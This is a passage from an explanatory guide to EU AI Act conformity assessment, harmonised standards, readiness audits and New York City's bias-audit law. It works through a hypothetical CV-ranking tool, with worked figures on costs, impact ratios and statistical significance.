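| 11, documentation | Write technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date | Describe the model, its data, its tests and its known limits |
| 12, logging | Build the system to record events automatically | Log each score with the version of the model that produced it |
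| 13, information | Give deployers usable instructions | List the kinds of job for which nobody has tested the tool |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Make a rejection as easy to reverse as to confirm |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each, and state the accuracy in the instructions | Test the tool on CVs that contain hidden instructions |
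| 17, quality management | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and responsibilities | Name the person who approves a new model |

Most of these requirements call for judgement. Article 9 does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and Article 15 does not give an accuracy figure. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write to support EU laws, should supply some of the missing detail, but by late October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliamentary Research Service keeps up to date.

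### Which procedure applies

Article 43 sets out the procedures for conformity assessment. A provider can find the right one by answering up to three questions.

1. Does a product law in Section A of Annex I cover the system? If so, the provider follows the procedure in that law, even if the system also appears in Annex III.
2. If not, is it one of the biometric systems in Annex III? If it belongs to any of the other seven areas, the provider uses internal control, which Annex VI describes, and no notified body (an outside assessor that an EU state has designated) takes part.
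3. If it is biometric, has the provider fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt in their place? If so, the provider may choose between internal control and a notified body. If not, it must go to a notified body, which follows Annex VII.

The listed biometric systems identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits, or infer their emotions. Software that only checks whether a candidate in a video interview matches her passport photo is not on the list. Because most of the standards are unfinished, every provider of a listed biometric system would need a notified body if the rules applied today. When the buyer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body (Zenner, 2024). Such an authority normally polices products already on sale.

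The Act's recitals, which give the reasons for its rules, explain why the other seven areas have no outside assessment. Existing certifiers knew product safety, but a hiring or credit system poses different kinds of risk, so legislators limited the role of outside bodies, at least at first.

### Internal control at the CV company

The ranking tool is neither a product under Annex I nor biometric, so the company uses internal control. Under Annex VI, it must verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that the technical documentation shows the tool complies with Articles 9 to 15, and that the tool's design process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

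Suppose the compliance officer does this in October 2027. She finds that the documentation describes version 4.2 of the model, but the company is about to sell version 4.3 and nobody has repeated the bias tests. She also reads the internal auditor's report on the rushed human reviews. If the screen makes a rejection easier to confirm than to reverse, she has good grounds to conclude that the tool does not meet Article 14. The company would have to redesign the screen before selling the tool.

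A less careful officer could quickly mark Article 14, which covers human oversight, as met after noting only that a reviewer sees every rejected application. Annex VI does not require her to be independent of the engineers, run new tests or send the file to anyone. The company could ask its internal auditor to check her work, but the auditor should not sign the result because declaring the tool compliant is a management decision.

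### What a notified body examines

Suppose a company sells a system that identifies banned fans in a stadium crowd, and has to use a notified body. The company applies with documents on its quality management system and the product's technical documentation, and the notified body examines both. Where relevant, the notified body gets full access to the training and test data, and it can require more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must run its own. It can also inspect the trained model, including its parameters, but only after exhausting other ways of verifying compliance.

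If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years and periodically audits the provider's quality management system. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The notified body examines the system much more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 auditors have to.

When AI is part of a regulated product, the provider covers the AI Act's requirements in the assessment the product already needs. The notified body that assesses tumour-detection software as a medical device, for example, also checks the AI requirements. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Toy makers can keep that option when they add AI only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements, so they cannot use it until those exist.

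Section B of Annex I covers cars, aircraft, trains and some other products. Most of the AI Act does not apply to them directly. Instead, the EU is adding similar requirements to each sector's laws.

### From declaration to reassessment

Once the tool passes, the CV company signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the tool's compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years. It then adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the marking. If an AI hiring tool has a CE marking without a number, an employer can infer that the provider did its own assessment.

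The company also registers the tool in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. The entry includes the tool's purpose, a short description of how it works and a copy of the declaration, but not the technical documentation. A rejected candidate could therefore confirm that the company had declared the tool compliant, but not read the bias tests behind the declaration.

After the sale, the company must follow a written plan to collect evidence of how the tool performs in use. It must also report serious incidents. The law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that these include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the company learned that the tool had illegally discriminated against older candidates, it would generally have 15 days to report this.

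The reports go to market surveillance authorities, which may be the first outsiders to examine the company's self-assessment. The authorities can demand documentation, data sets and source code, take complaints from anyone and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The text in Osborne Clarke defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The CV company would not need a new assessment if it retrained its model every month within limits described in its documentation. It would probably need one if it replaced the model or offered the tool for deciding which employees to dismiss.

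If an employer makes the substantial modification, it becomes the provider and has to do the assessment. The CV company must then share documentation and information about known failures, and give the employer technical access. Without this help, the employer could hardly assess a model it did not build.

### The 2026 amendment

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

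According to the amendment's recitals, the high-risk rules were delayed mainly because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Applying the rules on the original dates would have made compliance much more expensive. The European Commission had proposed linking their start to the availability of standards or other support. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply even if the standards are still missing.

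The later date also matters because of an exemption for older systems. If the CV company puts the ranking tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the company significantly changes the tool's design after that date. Until then, it can keep selling the same version to new customers without an assessment. Companies update software so often that the exemption may not last long, but it gives providers a reason to put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

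The amendment made several changes for notified bodies:

- A body that already assesses products such as medical devices can check AI requirements under its existing designation, if its authority has verified certain points, including its independence and its expertise. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.
- Where a product law provides for it, a body can submit one application and go through one assessment to be designated under both that law and the AI Act.
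- A list of codes now defines what each body may assess. A body for the stadium system would need the code for remote biometric identification, and might also need the one for AI that processes images and video. AI agents come under "other emerging AI technologies".
- The Commission's AI Office becomes responsible for outside assessments of certain systems, such as a biometric system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, and the provider pays them.

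For AI in regulated products, the assessment must now also cover the provider's quality management system. Machinery moved from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that providers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept.

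Even before the high-risk rules apply, providers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as candidates' ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. This change could help the CV company test its tool. Providers may use sensitive data only where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete it afterwards.

The EU left Annexes III, VI and VII unchanged, along with the text of Articles 9 and 12 to 15. It also kept internal control for all seven non-biometric areas of Annex III, so the ranking tool is still assessed the same way under Article 43.

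### Authorities and notified bodies so far

Each member state had to designate at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority by 2 August 2025. A notifying authority designates and monitors the bodies that assess AI systems, but does not assess the systems itself (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that 13 states had not announced their choices ten days before the deadline, and attributes the delays to slow legislation, national politics and disputes over who should get the powers.

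Almost a year later, on 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the Act, counted nine states with both authorities in place. Another twelve had appointed one authority or had made announcements or drafted laws, and six had appointed none. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. A version of the list with eight entries marks three of them as awaiting final adoption.

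Even the figure of nine may be too high. The Future of Life Institute included Denmark, citing a law in force since August 2025. But on 6 August 2026, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported that Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*).

None of these sources gives the number of notified bodies under the AI Act. But a state needs a notifying authority before it can designate a notified body, and none of the twelve states in the middle group had a confirmed authority in June, so at most nine states could have designated notified bodies by then. Germany was not among them, because its draft law still had to pass parliament. Since July, the authorities that designate assessors under existing product laws have been able to handle joint applications for the AI Act by default, which should help with medical devices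 but not with biometrics.

### Is self-assessment enough?

Internal control lets providers judge their own work in areas where a mistake can lead to someone being wrongly refused a job, a loan or asylum. Critics consider this too weak. The CV company wants to sell its tool, and the Act lets the company decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Unless it involves an outsider, nobody else might check the tool until a candidate complains, and candidates rarely learn why they were rejected. Even a complaint may not lead to an inspection if the state has no working market surveillance authority.

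A similar argument is under way over medical devices. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a reform of device law could take these products out of the AI Act. It says that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks, so they would benefit if legislators agreed, but if the association is right, the reform would also remove a safeguard for patients.

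Defenders of self-assessment argue that there are too few qualified assessors. For example, if the EU had 20 notified bodies for AI and each could assess 50 systems a year, they would need five years to assess 5,000 systems submitted when the rules took effect. Large companies could survive the wait more easily than start-ups, and employers might meanwhile keep using older tools that nobody had assessed.

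In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for existing medical devices to as late as 2028, largely because notified bodies could not certify them all in time. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate assessors for devices with AI. To avoid similar bottlenecks, the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, requires member states to strive to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, according to the text in Prighter's *Notification of conformity assessment bodies*.

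Outside assessors would not solve every problem with internal control. A notified body would have to apply the same vague requirements as the CV company, and the company would choose and pay it. But it would be more likely than the company to notice that the bias tests covered the wrong version of the model, and less likely to overlook the mistake because of a sales deadline.

The shortage of assessors is a strong reason not to require outside assessment of every high-risk system in 2027, but it does not justify ruling out the requirement permanently. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend the role of notified bodies to the other seven areas. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The Commission will have little evidence on internal control, because most self-assessments are still to come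 and the files will not be public.

Market surveillance authorities, which can already demand the files, could provide this evidence by inspecting a random sample of self-assessments each year and retesting the systems. By the same arithmetic as in the internal audit, if 59 randomly chosen assessments had no serious fault, the authorities could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all assessments had one. This would take far less work than assessing 5,000 systems, and the CV company would know that an outsider might check its file.

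## Preparing for the EU AI Act with standards and a readiness audit

The CV company has until December 2027 to show that its ranking tool meets the relevant articles of the EU AI Act, which leave most of the detail open. Harmonised standards should fill in much of that detail. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The company can also commission a readiness audit, which is a voluntary check of how far an organisation already meets a law that does not yet apply.

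### From a legal duty to an audit question

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have written procedures for tasks such as managing changes to those systems. An auditor can't test much against that wording, because a half-page memo might count as a procedure. A harmonised standard divides the duty into smaller requirements, each marked by the word "shall", and often specifies what the company must record. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, explains how the draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, turned Article 17 into controls that companies can implement and audit.

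That draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), requires a provider to determine which legal requirements its AI systems must meet and to review them systematically. An auditor can ask the CV company for its list, look at the date of the last review, and check whether the list includes the amendments of July 2026. If the last review was in March 2025, before the amendments, the company could hardly dispute a finding that its review is out of date.

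Companies don't have to use harmonised standards. The draft lists four ways to show that a system meets the Act, which companies can combine: a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, common specifications from the Commission, another standard, or the company's own technical solution.

A company that follows a cited standard gains a legal advantage called the presumption of conformity. After the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission compares it with the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof, so public authorities have to disprove conformity. For example, if the CV company follows a cited standard for approving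 new models, an authority that doubts the procedure has to show that it falls short of the law, whereas the company would have to show that the procedure complies if it had designed it from scratch.

The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers, and each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act. The company also has to follow those clauses in practice. If the CV company has a copy of the standard but ignores the clause on changes, the presumption doesn't cover how it handles changes.

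### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission later cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The decision took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on a Spanish engineering site.

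The committee revised the text before publishing it, so an auditor needs the final edition, but the draft shows the main parts:

- The provider identifies the legal requirements, decides which AI systems the quality management system covers, and writes a strategy for complying.
- Senior managers adopt a quality policy, assign responsibilities, and provide enough competent staff.
- Engineers follow set steps for design, development, testing, data management and product documentation.
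- After the sale, the provider controls suppliers and changes, monitors how the system performs, reports serious incidents and corrects failures.
- Managers review the quality management system and improve it.

Suppose the CV company rents a language model from a supplier to read the CVs before its own model ranks them. The supplier could update its model overnight and change the ranking of every candidate. The parts of the standard on suppliers and changes would require the company to have a way to learn of the update and test the tool again. An auditor could ask for the date of the supplier's last update and the results of the tests that followed.

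The draft also includes guidance on consulting people whose fundamental rights a system might affect. For the ranking tool, the CV company could consult older job seekers and people with disabilities, or organisations that represent them. Few software companies do this routinely, so the company probably has no records of such consultations.

Annex ZA matches EN 18286 to the Act. The standard supports compliance with Article 17, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* singles out. It does not give a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. For those, the draft refers the provider back to the four ways of showing compliance. The CV company could follow an excellent bias-testing procedure every month and still sell a tool that does not meet Article 10. EN 18286 also does not cover employers' obligations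 when they use the tool.

### The standards still in draft

The other harmonised standards are unfinished. The table gives the latest reported stage of each. It draws mainly on the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), and also on two catalogue entries, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft, and an enquiry is the stage when national standards bodies comment and vote.

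| Draft | Subject | Article of the Act | Latest reported stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Enquiry draft dated May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Due to reach the Commission by 15 June 2026, before enquiry |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data | 10 | Due to reach the Commission by 15 June 2026, before enquiry |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12, 13 and 14 | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
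| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | 12, in part | Enquiry due to close on 10 February 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Due to reach the Commission in early 2026, before enquiry |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Submitted to enquiry on 7 May 2026; publication listed for 12 January 2027 |

The drafts on bias and data matter most to a company that ranks people, and they were among the furthest behind.

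The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), sets out a process for managing risk but does not specify acceptable levels of risk. A provider would have to identify hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. It would also have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, compare each risk with them, reduce the risks that don't meet them, and then judge the remaining risks together. The CV company would still have to decide how many suitable candidates the tool may wrongly reject. An auditor could check when and how the company chose that number, but would have no figure in the standard to compare it with.

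EN 18286 took about eight and a half months to go from the close of its enquiry, at the end of January 2026, to its citation taking effect in October. ETUC reports that the draft received 1,288 comments and failed both tests for approval, one based on the number of national members in favour and one weighted by population. A revised text then went to a formal vote, which closed in June. Germany's public enquiry on the risk management draft closed on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If that draft takes equally long, the Commission will cite it in late July 2027, about four months before the rules apply to the ranking tool.

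To speed up the development of standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the formal vote when an enquiry ends in approval. The committee will then deal with the comments in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A company might therefore build its procedures on a text that the committee is already revising.

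Companies outside the committee cannot easily follow the work, because drafts are confidential until the enquiry. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed a new law on European standardisation. Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. It will change nothing unless it passes, so the CV company shouldn't plan around it.

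### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not be enough to show that the CV company complies with Article 17. The Commission asked for a separate standard because the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. ETUC notes that nobody intends to harmonise ISO/IEC 42001 under the Act. In early 2026 CEN and CENELEC held an enquiry on adopting it directly as a European standard, but adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity.

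ISO/IEC 42001 and the draft of EN 18286 have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives for AI responsibly, so a company that sells a tool for ranking job candidates can treat the risk of losing a large customer alongside the risk of harming candidates. In the draft of EN 18286, quality means fulfilling legal requirements. The draft contrasts this with ISO 9001, where quality includes meeting customers' expectations. A ranking tool that employers like but that illegally screens out older people would have poor quality under the EN 18286 definition.

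The company also has more freedom under ISO/IEC 42001. It can leave out a control if it justifies doing so, or exclude the ranking tool from the certificate's scope. Under EN 18286 the company also decides which systems its quality management system covers, but Article 17 applies to every high-risk system it sells, including any it leaves out.

Much of the earlier work remains useful. An annex to the draft shows which of its clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and the draft encourages companies to add the new requirements to their existing processes. The CV company could keep its internal audits, training records and document control system. It would probably have to add a strategy for complying with the Act, a plan for monitoring the tool after sale, and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities on time.

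### A readiness audit of the ranking tool

Suppose the CV company's internal auditor carries out a readiness audit in January 2027, nine months before the compliance officer is due to assess the tool. The auditor first confirms that the tool is high-risk and that the company is its provider, since a mistake about either would make the rest of the audit useless.

The auditor then sets the criteria, using the Act as amended. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is convenient for this because it marks additions in green and deletions in red. EN 18286 supplies the criteria for quality management. For the other requirements, the auditor uses the Act's articles and borrows questions from the drafts. The auditor marks each criterion "law", "cited standard" or "draft". The company must fix any gap marked "law" before December, but can reasonably wait to act on one marked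 "draft".

The auditor asks for records that already exist. If the risk assessment is dated the day before the audit, the auditor should note that too. The table shows possible findings.

| Requirement | Evidence sought | Gap | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Limits on acceptable risk, with dates; a list of hazards and foreseeable misuse | The company set its limit for gaps between groups after seeing the test results | A director approves the limits before the next test |
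| Data governance (Article 10) | The origin of the training data; checks for bias and missing groups | Most of the data are past decisions by three software firms, and nobody checked them for bias | Examine the data, add other employers, or stop selling the tool for other kinds of job |
| Logging (Article 12) | Twenty scores that the auditor tries to trace back | The logs omit the version of the model | Record the version with every score |
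| Human oversight (Article 14) | The reviewers' screen, quotas, timings and decisions | Half the reviews take less than ten seconds, and reversing a rejection needs a supervisor | Lower the quota, hide the score at first, and let reviewers reverse a rejection themselves |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | The tests behind the figure in the instructions | "95% accurate" means only that the tool agrees with past recruiters | Measure how many suitable candidates the tool rejects, for each kind of job |
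| Technical documentation (Article 11) | The file, compared with the version in service | The file describes an older model | Block each release until somebody updates the file |

The 95% accuracy figure can be misleading. If recruiters shortlisted 50 of 1,000 past applicants, a tool that rejected everybody would agree with them in 950 cases, and so would also be "95% accurate". Agreement with past recruiters is also a doubtful goal if those recruiters were biased. To get a more useful figure, the company could ask several experienced recruiters to judge a sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores, then count how many applicants the tool would reject among those the recruiters consider suitable.

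To check the logging, the auditor picks twenty scores from the last quarter and tries to find the CV, model version and reviewer behind each one. Suppose the company replaced the model twice during the quarter, and nobody can tell which version produced six of the scores. If one version later turned out to mark down older candidates, the company could not work out whom it had harmed. An engineer could probably fix the logging in a few days, but nobody can reliably add the missing versions to the old logs.

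The risk management gap would be embarrassing. The file says men's and women's shortlisting rates can differ by up to ten percentage points, and it is dated two days after a test that measured a difference of nine. The limit may be defensible, but nobody can now show that the company chose it on its merits rather than to fit the test result.

The auditor assigns each gap to a person, sets a deadline, and schedules the slowest repairs first. New training data could take months to obtain, because other employers have to agree to share their past decisions and the company needs a legal basis for using them. The auditor returns in the autumn to test the repairs on new records. The documentation gap in particular could easily come back if a sales manager persuades somebody to release a model before its documentation is ready.

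### What employers must prepare

The CV company's customers are deployers, and most of their duties are in Article 26. From December 2027, an employer that uses the ranking tool will have to:

- follow the instructions, for example by not using the tool for kinds of job that they exclude
- give human oversight to people who have the training, competence and authority for it
- make sure that any data it supplies, such as the job description, are relevant
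- monitor the tool, suspend its use if it seems dangerous, and report serious incidents
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell candidates that it uses a high-risk AI system to make or help make decisions about them.

If the employer also uses the tool on its own staff, for instance to choose people for promotion, it must tell those staff and their representatives beforehand. Under Article 86, in many cases a rejected candidate may ask the employer to explain what part the tool played in the decision.

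An employer can pay the CV company's staff to review the applications that the tool would reject, but it must still make sure that the reviewers are competent. Employers may wrongly assume that buying the software takes care of human oversight. The employer should ask how long the reviews take and how often reviewers overrule the tool, and put both figures in the contract. If the CV company won't say, the employer could review the rejected applications itself.

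Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. For hiring tools, Article 27 applies this duty to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. A city council that uses the ranking tool therefore needs an assessment, and a private company that runs a public hospital probably does too, but a furniture retailer does not. Banks that use AI to score people's creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life or health cover also need an assessment for those systems.

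The council would describe how and how often it will use the tool, who the tool could affect and how it might harm them, who will oversee it, and what the council will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would then send the results to the market surveillance authority. Suppose the council hires teaching assistants, many of whom return to work after raising children. It might find that the tool gives low scores to CVs with gaps, and decide that a member of staff will read every such application.

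In December 2025 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to these assessments. According to ETUC, it advises deployers to involve the people who may be affected, or their representatives, when judging how severe and how likely each harm is. The CV company can supply its test results and a list of known risks, but it can't do the whole assessment because it doesn't know who applies to the council or what happens to them after a rejection.

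### Cost and time

Estimates of the cost of complying with the Act differ a good deal. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification to cost another €3,000 to €7,500. It expected human oversight to cost the organisation using the system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes a more recent estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system to the Commission. That estimate applies to certain high-risk systems and covers only work that a company would not otherwise do, so a company that already tests for bias and keeps good records should pay less than one that does neither.

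A per-system figure is also hard to apply to quality management, because the CV company has to build one quality management system whether it sells one high-risk tool or ten. Since it sells only the ranking tool, it can't spread the cost across several products.

The repairs may cost more than all the paperwork. The tool marks about 12,000 applications for rejection each quarter. At the present quota of 72 seconds each, reviewing them takes 240 hours. If a proper review takes five minutes, the company needs 1,000 hours, or 760 more each quarter. At an assumed €25 an hour, that adds €76,000 a year, nearly twice the top of the range that Mills reports. The company could argue that the Act adds no cost because its own policy already required proper reviews, but it still has to pay for them.

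The audit itself is cheaper. If an outside auditor spent 15 days on it at €1,000 a day, the fee would be €15,000, and staff would also need time to answer questions. Buying standards adds comparatively little. DIN's edition of the draft risk management standard starts at €173.40.

Mills also mentions fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which are for practices that the Act bans outright. A provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the maximum is the lower of the two.

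Preparation time depends on the evidence the company wants to have. If the compliance officer is to assess the tool in October 2027 with a full quarter of records from the repaired process, that process has to run from July to September, and hiring more people cannot shorten this period. The company therefore has to finish its repairs by the end of June, five months after an audit in January.

### What the company gets for its money

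After the audit, the CV company has a list of gaps, some months to fix them, and the beginnings of an evidence file for its conformity assessment. If an employer asks about the accuracy figure in March, the company can explain what it means and say when a better one will be ready.

The audit does not protect the company from enforcement, because the Act gives readiness audits no legal status and a market surveillance authority can reach a different conclusion from the same records. The auditor may also have interpreted a vague article too generously, or tested the tool against a draft standard that the committee later changes. Even a perfect score applies only to the version tested, which the company may replace within months.

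A readiness report can even count against the company. If auditors report in January that the tool may mark down older candidates, and the company is still selling the same version a year later, an authority that obtains the report will see that the managers knew of the risk. Some companies may therefore prefer not to ask for a written report. But their managers would then have to repair the tool without a reliable list of its faults, and candidates would suffer the same harm.

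### Waiting for the standards or starting now

A company might wait because early work may be wasted. A company that built its quality management system on the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 then had to compare the system with a text revised after 1,288 comments. The remaining drafts could change as much. The European Union has already postponed the rules once, partly because the standards were late, and a small company might gamble that it will postpone them again.

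The timetable weakens this argument. If the Commission cites the risk management standard in late July 2027, the company will receive it a month after it has to finish its repairs, and the standards on bias and data may come later still. The rules apply from December even if none of the standards have arrived. The exemption for older systems would help only until the company significantly changed the tool's design.

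Most of the gaps in the table do not depend on the missing standards. Whatever the final standards say, a company will probably still need to know which version of its model rejected a candidate, and to choose its limit before seeing the result. The draft standard on risk management leaves the provider to set the acceptable level of risk, so the directors will have to decide this with or without the final text.

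The CV company therefore seems better off starting now, though not on every task. It should begin collecting broader training data, change the reviewers' quota and screen, log the model version, and bring its procedures into line with EN 18286, which the Commission has already cited. It can wait to buy specialised software for measuring bias or to redesign its log format, because the draft standards on those subjects could still change what it needs.

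## Bias audits and New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits, which compare how a hiring tool treats different groups. An employer in the city that uses the CV company's ranking tool may therefore already need an audit, well before the EU's rules on recruitment systems apply. The law was the first in the world to require bias audits for commercial software. Employers also have to publish the results, so outsiders have been able to study how a compulsory AI audit works in practice.

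### What the law requires

The city council passed the law in late 2021 and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which also enforces it. The department set them out in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or rank people for hiring or promotion, but only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. An employer meets that test if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses the output to overrule a conclusion it reached another way.

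If a New York hospital interviews the 20 candidates whom the CV company's tool ranks highest, it needs a bias audit. A bank that gives the tool's ranking the same weight as a written test does not need one. The law doesn't cover the company's old keyword filter, whoever uses it, because people chose the keywords and their weights. Groves and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that the definition excludes such tools even when someone sets the weights by hand in order to discriminate.

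An employer that the law covers must:

- have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit no more than a year before it uses the tool
- publish a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results
- tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and explain how to request another selection process if one is available (the employer need not offer one).

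The employer hires the auditor, who must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool. The auditor also must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

The CV company has no duties under this law, because the city regulates employers, not their vendors. Its customers will still ask it for data or a finished audit. Several employers can share one audit that pools their records, though an employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own records. Sharing saves money, but if women do badly at one hospital and well at fifty other employers, the average could hide the hospital's result.

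The rule gives auditors a good deal of freedom. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rule leaves open how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can also leave out certain periods, as long as the summary discloses this. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, but the rule doesn't specify how many records are enough.

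### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

The selection rate is the share of a group whom the tool moves forward. Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply to the hospital, and the tool passes 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%. The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by that of the most selected group:

15% ÷ 20% = 0.75

Women passed three-quarters as often as men. If they had passed at the men's rate, the tool would have put forward 160 women, 40 more than it did.

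Some tools give each candidate a score without deciding who passes. For these tools, the auditor finds all applicants' median score and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median. The impact ratio is again one group's rate divided by the highest group's rate.

The scoring rate can be misleading, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 500 of the men and 400 of the women score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the hospital interviews only the top 90 candidates, and 70 of them are men, it interviews 7% of the men and 2.5% of the women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.36.

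The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. With seven racial and ethnic categories, there are fourteen combined groups.

### The four-fifths rule and chance

US agencies that enforce discrimination law generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The ranking tool's ratio of 0.75 is below this threshold, but it would have been 0.8 if the tool had passed just eight more women. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, so the ratio alone cannot prove or rule out illegal discrimination.

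Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the hospital could publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, and keep using the tool without breaking that law. It could still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the difference could be due to chance. To check this, a statistician can divide the gap between the two rates by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance if men and women were equally likely to pass. Overall, 320 of the 1,800 applicants pass, or 17.8%, so the calculation is:

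z = (0.20 − 0.15) ÷ √(0.178 × 0.822 × (1/1,000 + 1/800)) ≈ 2.8

A result beyond about 2 in either direction is conventionally considered statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one less than 5% of the time. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as this one less than 1% of the time.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 200 of 1,000 | 120 of 800 | 0.75 | 2.8 |
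| A tenth as many | 20 of 100 | 12 of 80 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

With a tenth of the applicants, the ratio is the same, but chance would produce a gap at least this large almost 40% of the time. The hospital could not conclude much from that gap, and it could not conclude that the tool is fair either.

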